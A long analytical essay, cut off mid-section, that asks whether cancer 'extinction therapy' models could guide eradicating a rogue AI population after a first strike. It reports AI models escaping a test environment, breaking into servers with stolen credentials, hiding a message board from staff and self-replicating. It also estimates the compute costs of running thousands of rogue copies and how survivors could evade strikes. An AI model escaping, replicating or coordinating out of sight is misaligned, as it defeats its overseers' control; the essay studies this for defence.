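# Whether a Rogue AI Population Would Be Small and Uniform After a First Strike

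## Extinction therapy and its assumption about survivors

Extinction therapy is a proposed strategy for curing cancers that have spread through the body. A doctor gives a first treatment that kills most of the cancer cells and then, while the patient still seems to be responding well, switches to a second treatment that works differently. The second treatment can be fairly weak. The strategy assumes that the cells that survive the first treatment are few and similar, and that such a population can die out under a treatment that the original tumour would have survived.

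The same reasoning might apply to rogue AI systems, meaning copies of an AI model that run and spread without human authorisation, because they also multiply and are hard to get rid of. If defenders shut most of them down in one operation and the remaining copies were few and uniform, a second operation of a different kind might remove the rest. Otherwise, the comparison with cancer would be misleading. The assumption that survivors are few and uniform comes from ecology, particularly from work on why populations so often recover from a crash.

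### Evolutionary rescue

When conditions suddenly worsen for a population, its numbers fall, sometimes to zero. In other cases, a few members carry a variant that lets them survive the new conditions, and they multiply while the others die, so the population recovers. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (Dabi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes its hallmark as a U-shaped curve, in which population size falls steeply, reaches a low point and then grows again. The recovered population descends from resistant members, so whatever caused the crash no longer does it much harm.

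Rescue is more likely in a large population, which has more members that might be resistant. A slow-acting threat leaves more time for a resistant variant to appear, and a high mutation rate makes one appear sooner. Rescue also depends on whether resistant members existed before the threat began. Biologists call such differences standing variation, and they call differences that arise during or after the crash new variation. In a tumour, the population is the cancer cells, the threat is the drug, and the rescuing variant is a mutation that makes a cell resistant. The theory began in conservation, where people hope for rescue, but as *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* points out, it applies equally when extinction is the goal.

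### The two-strike proposal

In *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer* (2019), Gatenby, Zhang and Brown of the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida began by asking why prostate cancer that has spread still kills nearly everyone who has it, even though oncologists have many drugs that work against it. They suspected that the problem was more in how the drugs were used than in the drugs themselves. Standard practice is to give the best available drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate until the tumour visibly grows again. By then the surviving cells are resistant and have had time to multiply.

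Gatenby and colleagues compare this practice to the meteor that ended the dinosaurs. The force is enormous but indiscriminate, and in a patient, damage to healthy cells limits how much can be used. They note that most species went extinct less dramatically. One or more setbacks reduced a large, varied, widespread species to a small, scattered remnant with little genetic diversity. The remnant then died out from misfortunes that would hardly have affected the original population. Conservation biologists call the size below which extinction becomes very likely the minimum viable population.

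A doctor could do deliberately what bad luck did to those species. A first strike removes most of a population, and a second strike then targets the survivors through a different mechanism. The mechanism must differ because the first strike spares exactly those members that can withstand it. The plan is most vulnerable to what biologists call cross-resistance, a single change that protects against both strikes and would let the survivors of the first strike withstand the second as well.

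For prostate cancer, the 2019 proposal is that doctors begin with hormone therapy, wait until the blood marker for the tumour returns to normal, add twelve weeks of a second hormonal drug, abiraterone, and then give six cycles of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. This is awkward for doctors because they must change a treatment that is working. They must also treat a patient in whom they can see no tumour, so they cannot measure whether the new drug is doing anything.

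### Heath hens and goats

The main historical example in the 2019 paper is the heath hen, a large chicken-like bird once common on the east coast of North America. Gatenby and colleagues report that hunting and habitat loss had reduced it to 50 birds by 1870, all on the island of Martha's Vineyard. Local people protected them, and by 1915 there were about 2,000. Over the next few years a fire destroyed part of the breeding area, several winters were unusually harsh, and a poultry disease arrived. The last heath hen died in 1932.

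This fits the theory less neatly than it first seems, because it is better evidence that uniformity and crowding are dangerous than that small numbers are. The 50 birds grew to some 2,000 over 45 years before the misfortunes that ended the species, so small numbers alone can't account for the extinction. But the birds' range had not recovered, and presumably neither had their diversity. All 2,000 lived in the same place and descended from at most 50 survivors, so one fire or one disease could reach a large share of them.

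A closer parallel is the deliberate eradication of feral goats on the Galápagos Islands, where the population grew to between 140,000 and 250,000 on three islands in the late twentieth century. Gatenby, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2020), in *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Anthropocene Extinctions*, recount how sharpshooters in trucks and helicopters killed about 90% of them. The rest could not be caught this way, perhaps because they had learned to run for the forest when they heard a helicopter, and they began to breed. More shooting from the air would have achieved little, so the rangers used "Judas goats", sterilised females coated in hormones and fitted with radio trackers, which sought out the hidden groups and led hunters to them. The last feral goats died in 2005.

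Two details of this story matter for AI. Ten percent of the original herd is between 14,000 and 25,000 animals, so a first strike can kill a large percentage of a population and still leave many survivors. And if the helicopter story is right, individual goats learned to avoid helicopters within their own lifetimes, so no gene for avoiding them had to spread through the herd. The second strike worked because it exploited a trait the wary goats still shared, their liking for the company of other goats.

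### Simulated tumours

The 2020 paper also tests the timing of the second strike in simulated tumours of up to about 10,000 cells. The first drug kills about 90% of the cells and continues throughout the simulation. The second treatment happens once and removes 40% of the remaining cells. When the simulated doctor waited for the tumour to become visible again, as real doctors usually do, the second treatment only delayed its return. When the second treatment came as soon as the tumour had become undetectable, the tumour died out.

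Gatenby and colleagues then weakened the second strike so that it removed only 20% of the tumour cells, and varied its timing. It eliminated the tumour in every run shown if it came while cell numbers were still falling. At the low point it only delayed the relapse, in some runs by years, and once regrowth had begun it was useless. Giving both treatments together at the start cleared the tumour in only 2 of 15 runs. The researchers had expected the low point to be the best time, but it was slightly too late because resistant cells had already begun to spread into the space left by the dead ones. When they added a stronger Allee effect, which is ecologists' term for members of a population doing worse when there are fewer of them, the second strike also worked at the low point.

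The model makes the strategy look better by assuming that the second strike removes the same share of cells whatever their traits, so no cell can resist it. The simulations are therefore informative about timing and how small populations behave, but they provide almost no evidence on whether any survivors could withstand a real second strike.

### The leukaemia precedent and the current trials

The best evidence that something like extinction therapy can cure people comes from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Chen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 10% of patients reached long-term remission or cure in 1962–1966, compared with more than 90% in 2000–2017. Treatment now starts with four to six weeks of combined drugs, called induction, after which 95% of patients have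 no detectable disease. Without waiting for a relapse, doctors then give several months of different drugs, changing the combination every few weeks or months, followed by two or three years of lower-dose maintenance.

That does look like a first strike followed by a series of others. But doctors arrived at it by trial and error over several decades of clinical studies, and researchers described it in evolutionary terms only later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new drugs account for part of the improvement, and each phase uses several drugs at once, which slows resistance by itself. Switching early, before any relapse, is compatible with a very high cure rate, but it is harder to say how much the switching contributes. Brown, one of the three researchers behind the 2019 proposal, is also among those who interpret the treatment's history as a series of strikes.

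Osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, is a simpler case with a similar ambiguity. After surgery alone, about 80% of children whose tumour seemed confined to one place developed lethal metastases within two years. With chemotherapy after the surgery, the figure fell to as low as 10%. The 2019 paper suggests that the drugs pushed tiny hidden colonies of cells below a viable size. The drugs may instead have killed the colonies outright, with no threshold involved.

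Trials of the deliberate version are small, and none has yet been conclusive. The prostate cancer trial at Moffitt began in January 2022. Its registry entry, *First Strike, Second Strike Therapies*, lists 32 participants and July 2027 as the expected date for the main data. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05189457*, which monitors whether American trials report on time, showed no results in December 2025. A second trial concerns rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer that mostly affects young people. It aims to raise the share of patients who go three years without a relapse or other setback from 6% to 35%, according to UNC's *Evolutionary inspired therapy for newly diagnosed, metastatic, Fusion Positive Rhabdomyosarcoma*. MedPath's *Evolutionary Therapy for Rhabdomyosarcoma* gives a target of 28 patients, but the more recent registry entry of the same title lists 12. Patients and their doctors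 chose among four treatment schedules because the schedules were too different for random assignment to be fair, the trial's leader explained in MDedge's *Adaptive therapy borrows from nature to keep rhabdomyosarcoma in check*. With only 12 patients in four self-chosen groups, the trial can't show much about which schedule is best.

Trials in breast cancer and in Ewing sarcoma, another cancer of the young, are also under way. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which Gatenby co-wrote, calls extending extinction therapy to widespread breast cancer "an unproven hypothesis at this time". Anyone who applies extinction therapy to another field is therefore borrowing a plausible idea that has one encouraging precedent but is not yet a demonstrated method.

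### What a rogue AI population would consist of

Asking whether few members survive requires knowing what counts as a member. This is obvious for cells or goats but not for software, because the same model can be running in a thousand places, stored on a disk, or both.

A running copy is an active AI system that can act and help start further copies. A stored copy is a saved file of a model, perhaps with its software and notes, that does nothing until something starts it. The core of both is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A scaffold is the instructions, tools, memory and code around the weights that let the model act as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

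Only running copies count towards the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use essentially this rule in a mathematical model of how groups of AI agents grow or shrink. In their model, copying weights to a new machine adds a member only if it produces an active system that can help add more members. A controlling agent and the sub-agents it directs count as one member when they act as one system. Agents might add members by stealing the access keys that let software use a model on a company's servers, breaking into other people's computers and installing an open-weight model there, or smuggling out their own weights. Members drop out when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access, or are detected and shut down.

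The counting rule matters because a first strike could stop 99% of the running copies and leave every stored copy intact. The simulated tumours in the cancer models have no equivalent of a stored copy, since every cell in them is either alive and exposed to the drug or dead.

### What has happened by late 2026

Parts of the rogue AI scenario have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left what was meant to be a highly isolated test environment, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information to help them with an assigned task. They had also set up a hidden message board to swap ideas, and according to The Washington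 Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), staff didn't notice for weeks.

Supervised experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also had models break into machines and set up copies of themselves there. Every model that completed the whole sequence was publicly available. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

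In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes full escape, after which a model would keep running on computers its developer doesn't control, from breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments, both of which have happened. In October 2026 he still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. A self-sustaining rogue population, which would need a full escape and then continued growth, is more hypothetical still.

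Applying extinction therapy to such a population is therefore an extrapolation, and no published work appears to make it. The closest is Cadotte's *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026), which likens AI safeguards to chemotherapy and antimicrobial drugs that leave resistant survivors behind. It also gives a constructed example that serves as a warning for anyone planning sequential strikes. In the example, either of two controls used alone drives a population to extinction, but alternating between them makes it double every generation. Crawley and Tanaka's ecological work is also close, but it deals with how a population begins to grow rapidly.

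People who rehearse AI emergencies sometimes expect the reverse of what extinction therapy predicts. The LessWrong post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers worldwide. This took them a few months, by which time a very capable system was hiding on a handful of computers, and most of the players agreed that they had lost. A game proves nothing about real systems, but this one shows that someone worried about AI might see defeat where an oncologist would see near-victory. Which of them is right depends on what the few survivors are like.

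### Five questions about the survivors

The assumption that survivors would be few and uniform combines several claims, some of which could be false while others are true. To separate them, suppose that a hypothetical rogue population has 10,000 running copies and that a first strike leaves 100.

The absolute number of surviving copies matters because a second strike has to stop every one of them. A first strike that stops 99% of 10,000 copies leaves 100, but the same strike against a million leaves 10,000, as many as the first example started with.

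The heath hens took 45 years to grow from 50 to 2,000 because each new bird had to hatch and grow up. An AI population can restart from stored copies as fast as someone, or some surviving copy, can find hardware to run them on. If that is quick, the 100 survivors may make up the whole population only briefly, and even a second strike that stopped all of them would not eliminate it.

Cancer cells seem to be more fragile when they are few because they rely on one another, for instance to produce a strong enough signal for new blood vessels to grow. Whether a lone AI copy is worse off than one among thousands depends on how much the copies rely on one another to find computers and get into them. If each copy can do this by itself, a group of 100 grows at the same percentage rate as a group of 10,000.

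Copies of one model form a clonal population, meaning that they were all copied from a single original, so a weakness in one is likely to be a weakness in all. But 100 survived when 9,900 did not, and their vulnerability to a second strike depends on why. If they were lucky, they are as vulnerable as the others were, and repeating the first strike might be enough. If they survived because of some difference, such as another scaffold or a better-hidden server, the first strike has selected for that difference, which could also protect them from the second.

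Survivors can change at different speeds. A tumour can adapt only after a mutation arises during cell division, whereas the goats apparently needed only to learn the sound of a helicopter. A running AI copy's scaffold is largely text and code, which the copy may be able to edit without waiting for a new generation. If survivors can alter themselves within hours, a second strike planned for the following week will hit a different population from the one it was designed for.

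## What the mathematics requires of a struck population

A second strike fails if even one member of the population can withstand it and multiply. Srishti Patil and three colleagues modelled this risk mathematically in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (2025). Their model is of tumours, but it contains little biology beyond birth, death and inherited resistance, so it can also indicate what a group of surviving AI copies would have to be like for a second strike to eliminate it.

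### The two-strike model

The model has two drugs and four types of cell. Sensitive cells die under either drug. Some cells resist only the first drug, some resist only the second, and doubly resistant cells resist both. A doctor gives the first drug until a chosen switching time, then stops it and gives the second. Cells can gain resistance by mutation but can't lose it.

In the default version, the tumour starts with a million sensitive cells, 100 cells that resist only the first drug and 100 that resist only the second. It has no doubly resistant cells, because a tumour that grew from one sensitive cell is unlikely to contain any when treatment begins. If there were any, extinction would be very unlikely whatever the doctor did.

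In this version, resistant cells divide only half as often as sensitive ones. Under the first drug, the number of sensitive cells falls by about two thirds each day, while the number of cells that resist it grows by about half. After about a week, the tumour reaches its low point of roughly 2,000 cells, about three quarters of which resist the first drug, and then it regrows.

### The chance of extinction

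The chance that the tumour dies out is exp(−E), where E is the expected number of rescue lineages. A rescue lineage is a family of cells that can grow under the second drug and becomes established. The formula is the standard one for the chance that no event happens when events are rare and independent and E are expected. The chance of extinction is 95% when E is 0.05, 37% when E is 1, and 5% when E is 3.

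E has three sources:

E = p × (A + B + C)

Here p is the chance that a cell capable of growing founds a lasting lineage rather than one that dies out by bad luck in its first few generations. It is about 0.74 in the default version.

A is the number of cells that resist only the second drug at the time of the switch. These cells were dying under the first drug, but they start to grow as soon as the doctor stops it.

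B is the number of doubly resistant cells that appear by mutation before the switch. It depends on how many singly resistant cells there are, how often they mutate and how long the first treatment lasts.

C is the number of new mutants resistant to the second drug that arise after the switch, while the rest of the population is dying. It is smaller when fewer cells remain and when the second drug kills faster.

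Cells that resist only the first drug make up most of the survivors, but they can't rescue the tumour unless they mutate, because the second drug kills them. A fairly large remnant can therefore still be very likely to die out. With the default values, switching drugs at the low point gives about a 99% chance of extinction even though some 2,000 cells are still alive. About half of the remaining risk that the tumour survives comes from B, and the rest comes in roughly equal amounts from A and C.

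The same arithmetic applies to the invented case in which 100 of 10,000 running copies survive a first strike. If each survivor has an independent 1% chance of withstanding the second strike and rebuilding the population, E is 1 and the chance of eliminating all of them is only about 37%. For a 95% chance of success, each survivor's chance could be no higher than about 1 in 2,000. This calculation leaves out new variants that arise after the second strike begins.

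### Timing the second strike

The best time to switch in this model is close to the population's low point, slightly before or after it depending on the details. Since no doctor could hit that time exactly, Patil and colleagues also compared switching early with switching late, and found that slightly late is usually better than slightly early.

Continuing the first drug kills more of the cells that resist only the second drug, so A falls, but it also gives doubly resistant cells more time to appear, so B rises. In most of the cases studied, A falls faster than B rises, so a short delay helps. The benefit mostly disappears if no cells resisted the second drug at the start.

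Striking late the second time is also safer than striking early because, under the model's default settings, the tumour shrinks much faster than it regrows. If survivors regrew faster than the first strike had removed the others, striking early would be safer. That could easily be true of software, which can multiply as fast as it can find hardware. Even in the tumour model, a second strike that waits for a visible relapse comes too late.

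The 2020 simulations by Gatenby and colleagues favoured an earlier second strike, made while cell numbers were still falling. Patil and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the Allee effect in those simulations, which made even the most resistant cells decline once the population was moderately below its low point. Removing another 20% of the tumour could therefore be enough to make extinction inevitable. The newer model has no Allee effect and no such threshold, so a small population helps only because fewer cells produce fewer rescuers.

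This gives two separate reasons for wanting a small remnant, only one of which depends on small groups being fragile. If AI copies did just as well in small groups as in large ones, there would be no threshold to help the two-strike strategy, but the formula would still apply.

### How large a population two strikes can eliminate

For a 95% chance of extinction, the tumour can start with at most about 7 million cells, assuming the default values, a switch at the low point and no competition between cells for space. With a single drug, the tumour would have to start with only about 700 to 7,000 cells, which is three to four orders of magnitude fewer. Even with a second strike, the chance of extinction never exceeds 40% when the tumour starts with more than 100 million cells, however well the doctor times the switch.

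The limit exists because larger tumours contain more resistant cells at the start and produce more during treatment, so E grows roughly in proportion to the starting size. Patil and colleagues modelled only two strikes, but they expect that further strikes would extend the method to larger tumours.

They also varied the starting size from 10,000 to 10 million cells and asked how small the tumour had to be at the switch for extinction to be very likely. This threshold changed by no more than a factor of ten, although the starting size changed by a factor of a thousand. The threshold is therefore closer to an absolute number of cells than to a percentage of the starting size.

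How hard each strike should hit is less clear. Two strong drugs gave the highest chance of extinction, 0.99 with ideal timing. A weak first drug followed by a strong second one reached only 0.94, but it let the doctor switch drugs at a wider range of tumour sizes before the low point. The slower decline gave cells that resisted only the second drug more time to die out. This advantage vanished unless resistance reduced a cell's fitness and many cells resistant only to the second drug existed at the start.

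### Fifty simulated patients

The formula tracks average numbers of cells. Dabi and colleagues instead simulated the cells one by one, letting each tumour grow from a single cell to about a million before treatment. In every cycle, each cell divided, the daughter cells could mutate, and then, without treatment, 20% of the cells died. In the main runs, each drug also killed 75% of the cells not resistant to it. Resistance did not reduce a cell's fitness, and the model had no Allee effect.

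The chance of extinction was low if the second drug came after only one cycle of the first. It usually peaked after seven to nine cycles and then fell. At low mutation rates the peak was broad, so mistiming the switch by a cycle or two lowered the chance only slightly. At higher rates the peak was lower and narrower.

To find out why the timing of the drug switch mattered, the researchers created 50 simulated patients, each with a particular mutation rate and drug strength. For each switching time they tested, they fixed the tumour's history up to the switch, including every birth, death and mutation, and then ran 100 random continuations. They could then compare how the same tumour would have developed if the doctor had changed drugs earlier or later, which is impossible with a real patient.

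For many of the patients, the best time to switch drugs was at the tumour's low point. With a mutation rate of 25 in a million, switching at that point came within 3% of the best achievable result for about 70% of them. In other patients, a few cells that resisted the second drug were still alive at the low point, and switching then almost always failed. Giving the first drug for one or more extra cycles could eliminate those cells, which sharply raised the chance of extinction even though the tumour as a whole had started to grow again.

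The first strike can therefore shrink the population and also remove members that would have survived the second strike, because resistance to the second strike doesn't protect them from the first. Across all the main runs, at the best switching time, tumours with no cells resistant to the second drug died out 99% of the time. Tumours with up to 0.1% resistant cells died out 6% of the time, and those with more than 0.1% never did.

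Population size predicted extinction less well than the probability that any resistance to the second drug was present. Dabi and colleagues calculated each factor's rank correlation with the chance of extinction, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. The correlation was −0.996 for the probability of resistance and −0.852 for population size. It was only −0.537 for the average share of resistant cells, because even a small share was usually enough to rescue the tumour.

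These numbers probably exaggerate how decisive a resistant cell would be in a real tumour. The simulated tumours were far smaller than most that doctors treat, and once a tumour has shrunk to a few hundred cells, a single cell is more than 0.1% of it. The simulations therefore couldn't show what happens when resistance is extremely rare. This limitation matters less for small AI populations. In the invented case, one resistant copy among 100 survivors would be 1% of the population.

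The low point is also hard to recognise until it has passed. In another set of simulated patients, the researchers waited until the tumour had grown 10% from its minimum before switching, and more than 90% of runs still ended in extinction. Waiting for 150% growth reduced this to about 80%. A defender could therefore act somewhat late, but only if they could count survivors accurately enough to notice a small rebound. Patil and colleagues likewise make monitoring a condition of the strategy. Counting hidden AI copies might be harder than tracking a tumour through a blood marker.

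Dabi and colleagues advise using the stronger drug first, which is simpler than the earlier model's advice. At a mutation rate of 30 in a million, two equally strong drugs succeeded in about 81% of runs. Weakening the second drug made hardly any difference, but weakening the first cut the figure to about 61%. The two papers don't really conflict, because the case for a weak first strike depended on resistance slowing growth, an effect these simulations left out. For AI, the question would be whether the changes that protect a copy from the second strike also slow its spread.

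### When one change protects against both strikes

Everything so far assumes that a cell needs a separate mutation to resist each drug. Dabi and colleagues also simulated cross-resistance and used the results to compare giving the drugs in sequence with giving both at once.

Without cross-resistance, giving two drugs simultaneously worked better than giving them in a well-timed sequence, even when each simultaneous drug killed 45% of sensitive cells per cycle and each sequential drug killed 90%. A cell resistant to one drug was still exposed to the other, and cells resistant to both were very rare.

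Sequential treatment worked better than simultaneous treatment when cross-resistance was fairly strong. In one comparison, a single mutation gave half of full protection against both drugs. The researchers set the sequential drugs to kill 80% of sensitive cells and the simultaneous drugs to kill 40% each, to keep the total dose the same. The cells went extinct in 63% of runs with sequential treatment and 10% with simultaneous treatment.

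According to the survival formula in the simulations, half-protected cells decline by about 4% per cycle under one drug at full strength, while cells fully resistant to that drug multiply. The second drug then kills most of these resistant cells. Under both drugs at half strength, the half-protected cells increase by about 2% per cycle, so the treatment selects for cells that can survive it.

But the sequence has this advantage only because the two drugs in the combination had to share a fixed dose. If a patient could tolerate both drugs at full strength at once, the same formula implies that half-protected cells would decline by more than 40% per cycle. Patil and colleagues similarly point out that two drugs can each be strong enough to work alone, yet too weak to contain resistant cells when toxicity forces the doctor to divide a limited dose between them.

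For defenders facing rogue AI, this makes two separate strikes a second-best plan. The simulations suggest that they should carry out both at once if they can do so at full strength. A sequence makes sense if limited staff, or the damage to legitimate computer systems, prevents this. Neither plan works well when cross-resistance is nearly complete. In that case the first drug no longer selects against the cross-resistant cells, which already resist the second. A copy hidden on a server that defenders don't know about might be similarly resistant, since it could escape any strike that begins with a list of known machines.

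### Small populations and uniform populations

A population can be small without being uniform, or the reverse, but descriptions of extinction therapy tend to present small size and low diversity as a single result of the first strike. Soyano and colleagues, for example, write that it "reduces tumor population size and genetic diversity". It often does reduce both. But in the simulated patients who did better when treatment continued into regrowth, the tumours were becoming larger and more uniform at the same time, and the second strike became more likely to succeed.

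*Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. It simulates a bacterial population with the same four types under two alternating antibiotics. The doses were weak enough that a population of about 50 sensitive bacteria could survive either drug indefinitely. Bacteria resistant to the current drug reached about 100. But the model assumed strong collateral sensitivity, which means that resistance to one drug makes a cell much more vulnerable to the other.

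When the drugs switched, the larger populations were often the ones that died out. They consisted almost entirely of bacteria that resisted the old drug and were very vulnerable to the new one. The smaller populations, in which bacteria sensitive to the old drug still dominated, usually survived. Switching very quickly failed because the type vulnerable to the new drug had no time to take over.

The model also shows that a little variation can save a population. A population of two sensitive bacteria and 95 that resisted only the current drug had about a 55% chance of dying out after the switch. Adding a single doubly resistant cell cut this to about 26%, although it made the population only about 1% larger.

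Uniformity was useful here because the bacteria shared a weakness that the next drug could exploit. A population in which every cell was doubly resistant would be just as uniform but would survive both drugs. The results also depend on strong collateral sensitivity in both directions, which many pairs of strikes might lack. For example, an AI copy that survives losing its cloud accounts by moving to stolen hardware hasn't necessarily become easier to remove in some other way.

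The number of survivors and their likeness also affect the calculation differently. In the invented case, each of the 100 survivors had an independent 1% chance of withstanding the second strike, which gave only a 37% chance of eliminating them all. Suppose instead that the copies are so alike that either all of them withstand the strike or none does. If the chance that all withstand it is still 1%, the chance of eliminating all 100 rises to 99%. But if that shared chance is 50%, half of all attempts leave the whole group untouched.

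A milder version of this effect appears in the tumour model. When treatment was weak and resistance had no cost, the number of cells resistant to the second drug varied more from run to run than the formula assumes. Many runs had none, so tumours died out more often than the formula predicted. The formula assumes that rescuers arise independently, so it underestimates the chance of extinction when resistance comes in clusters, as it might among copies of the same AI model.

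### New variation and outside reservoirs

A small and uniform population can still recover if it changes quickly. In the formula, B and C both depend on how many members there are, how often each produces a resistant variant, and how long they have to do so. If a strike cut a population from 10,000 to 100, but each survivor produced resistant variants a hundred times as often as members did before, the population would still produce as many of them in the same time.

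Patil and colleagues found that much higher mutation rates make two-strike therapy ineffective. Their default is 2.5 resistance mutations per million cells per day for each drug. If the rate is a hundred times higher and everything else stays the same, their formula gives about a 10% chance of extinction, instead of 99%. The real chance would be even lower, because a tumour that mutated so quickly would have started treatment with more resistant cells.

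Chen and colleagues write that each new drug combination in leukaemia treatment lasts long enough to work but not long enough for resistance to evolve. This schedule is possible only if the treatment works faster than the cells adapt. Whether a strike on AI would also be fast enough depends on how quickly copies can find changes that protect them.

In the simulations by Dabi and colleagues, more than 97% of the tumours that recovered already contained cells resistant to the second drug when treatment switched. Some of those cells could have arisen during the first treatment, so this doesn't show that new variation is unimportant. The highest mutation rate in these runs was only 62 in a million per genome per cycle, and a population that changed much faster could depend far more on variants that arose after the second strike began. When the researchers let resistance build up gradually from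 many small mutations, the results were similar overall, but high mutation rates lowered the chance of extinction even further.

The other condition is that nothing can restart the population from outside, which both tumour models assume. Dabi and colleagues list refugia, places a drug can't reach, among the features future versions could include. Molina-Hernández and colleagues likewise exclude new bacteria arriving from other patients.

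An outside source of resistant members would add a fourth term to the formula, equal to the number that arrive. Unlike the other terms, it wouldn't shrink with the population, and it would grow for as long as the source lasted. If one resistant member arrived every ten days on average and always established itself, the chance of no rescue within 30 days would be 5%, even if the second strike had killed every original survivor.

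Stored copies of an AI model could be such a source. A copy started after the second strike ended wouldn't need to resist it. Defenders would have to find the stored file or keep the strike going for as long as someone might run the file.

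## How many running copies a first strike would leave

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but running a copy takes chips, electricity and enough money to pay for both. These needs limit how large a rogue population could be when a first strike arrives and determine how many machines defenders would have to find.

### What it takes to run a large model

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes several GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running AI models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits on a server with eight B300s, and if it runs on Nvidia's B200s instead,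 it needs at least 16.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $9.32 an hour to rent a B300 on demand in November 2026. Renting eight for a month would therefore cost about $54,000, or about $29,000 at the median price for reserving in advance. Older chips also work. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100s for $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month, although the official instructions called for newer hardware. Keeping the newest chips away from a rogue population wouldn't be enough to stop it from running a large model.

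Smaller models cost less to run. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s for an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, which would cost about $27,000 a month at the prices Sarı reports. vLLM (2026) fitted DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese open-weight model, onto two GB300 chips by storing its weights at lower precision. That would cost $14,000 a month if a GB300 is priced about the same as a B300.

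A model with about 1% as many weights as Kimi K3 can run on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card that rents for 48 cents an hour, or about $350 a month. But a model that small would probably be much worse than Kimi K3 at breaking into computers or earning money, so a population of such models might not last long even if nobody attacked it.

Even with enough money, a rogue population could have trouble finding chips to rent. Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10% of B300 listings in November, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090. The true shares may be higher, since the stock status of some listings was unknown. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a GPU cluster to trying to buy drugs. A rogue population would have to compete with well-funded companies for chips, unless it stole access to chips that someone else had already rented.

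### Many copies on one server

A single server can host more than one running copy, since agents working on separate tasks count as separate copies even if they share one set of weights in memory. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 running in vLLM on two GB300s handled 512 short requests at once. Agents on long tasks each need much more memory, so a server could hold fewer of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each eight-chip server runs 50 copies of a model like Kimi K3. The hypothetical population of 10,000 copies would then need 200 servers containing 1,600 B300s. Renting them would cost about $10.9 million a month, so each copy would have to bring in about $1,100 a month, legally or not. The servers would draw nearly 3 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 2,000 American homes. They would be hard to hide in one building, but less conspicuous if scattered among ordinary data centres.

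Ten thousand is a plausible number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI recently ran about that many at once on a single mathematical problem, though OpenAI chose to run them and paid for the computing.

For the same $10.9 million a month, a population could instead rent about 31,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards and run one small model on each. A first strike that reached 99% of the machines would leave two of the large servers or about 310 of the gaming cards. If small models were capable enough to sustain themselves, they could be much harder to eliminate, because defenders would have to find many more machines.

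### Estimates of how large a population could grow

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early analysis of the problem in November 2024. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a rogue population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They thought authorities would struggle to shut down copies running on hidden clusters of computers.

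At 2026 prices, the lower end of that range looks much easier to reach than the upper end. If one running copy did the work of one person, and 50 copies still shared a server, 1,000 copies would need 20 servers, at about $1.1 million a month. A million copies would need 20,000 servers with 160,000 B300s, at about $1.1 billion a month. The AI could avoid the bill by stealing computing power, but the owners of that many chips would probably notice that the chips had stopped doing their usual work. A large population would cost less if the models were smaller or more efficient.

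More recent warnings are vaguer about numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In the same article Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how an AI might move to an outside computing provider. It would then be hard to unplug, because it would be paying for the service itself or the people paying wouldn't know it was there.

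Other experts quoted there were unconvinced. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents in that summer's incidents had done what their developers trained them to do, in test environments with very lax security. This is a fair objection to treating those incidents as rebellions, but it is less relevant to how many copies could run, since a badly secured system gives agents access to hardware whatever their motives.

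The mathematical model by Crawley and Tanaka doesn't give a maximum population either. It assumes that as the population grows, computing power and stolen credentials don't run short and each copy's risk of removal stays the same. Both assumptions are reasonable for early growth, which the model is meant to describe. They would probably fail in a large population, because the copies would compete for scarce chips and attract more attention. Either effect could slow growth well before the population reached millions.

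### Measures with worldwide reach

Any one government would struggle to strike a rogue population spread across many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research institute, assessed three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer considered only an AI so dangerous that stopping it might justify extreme damage.

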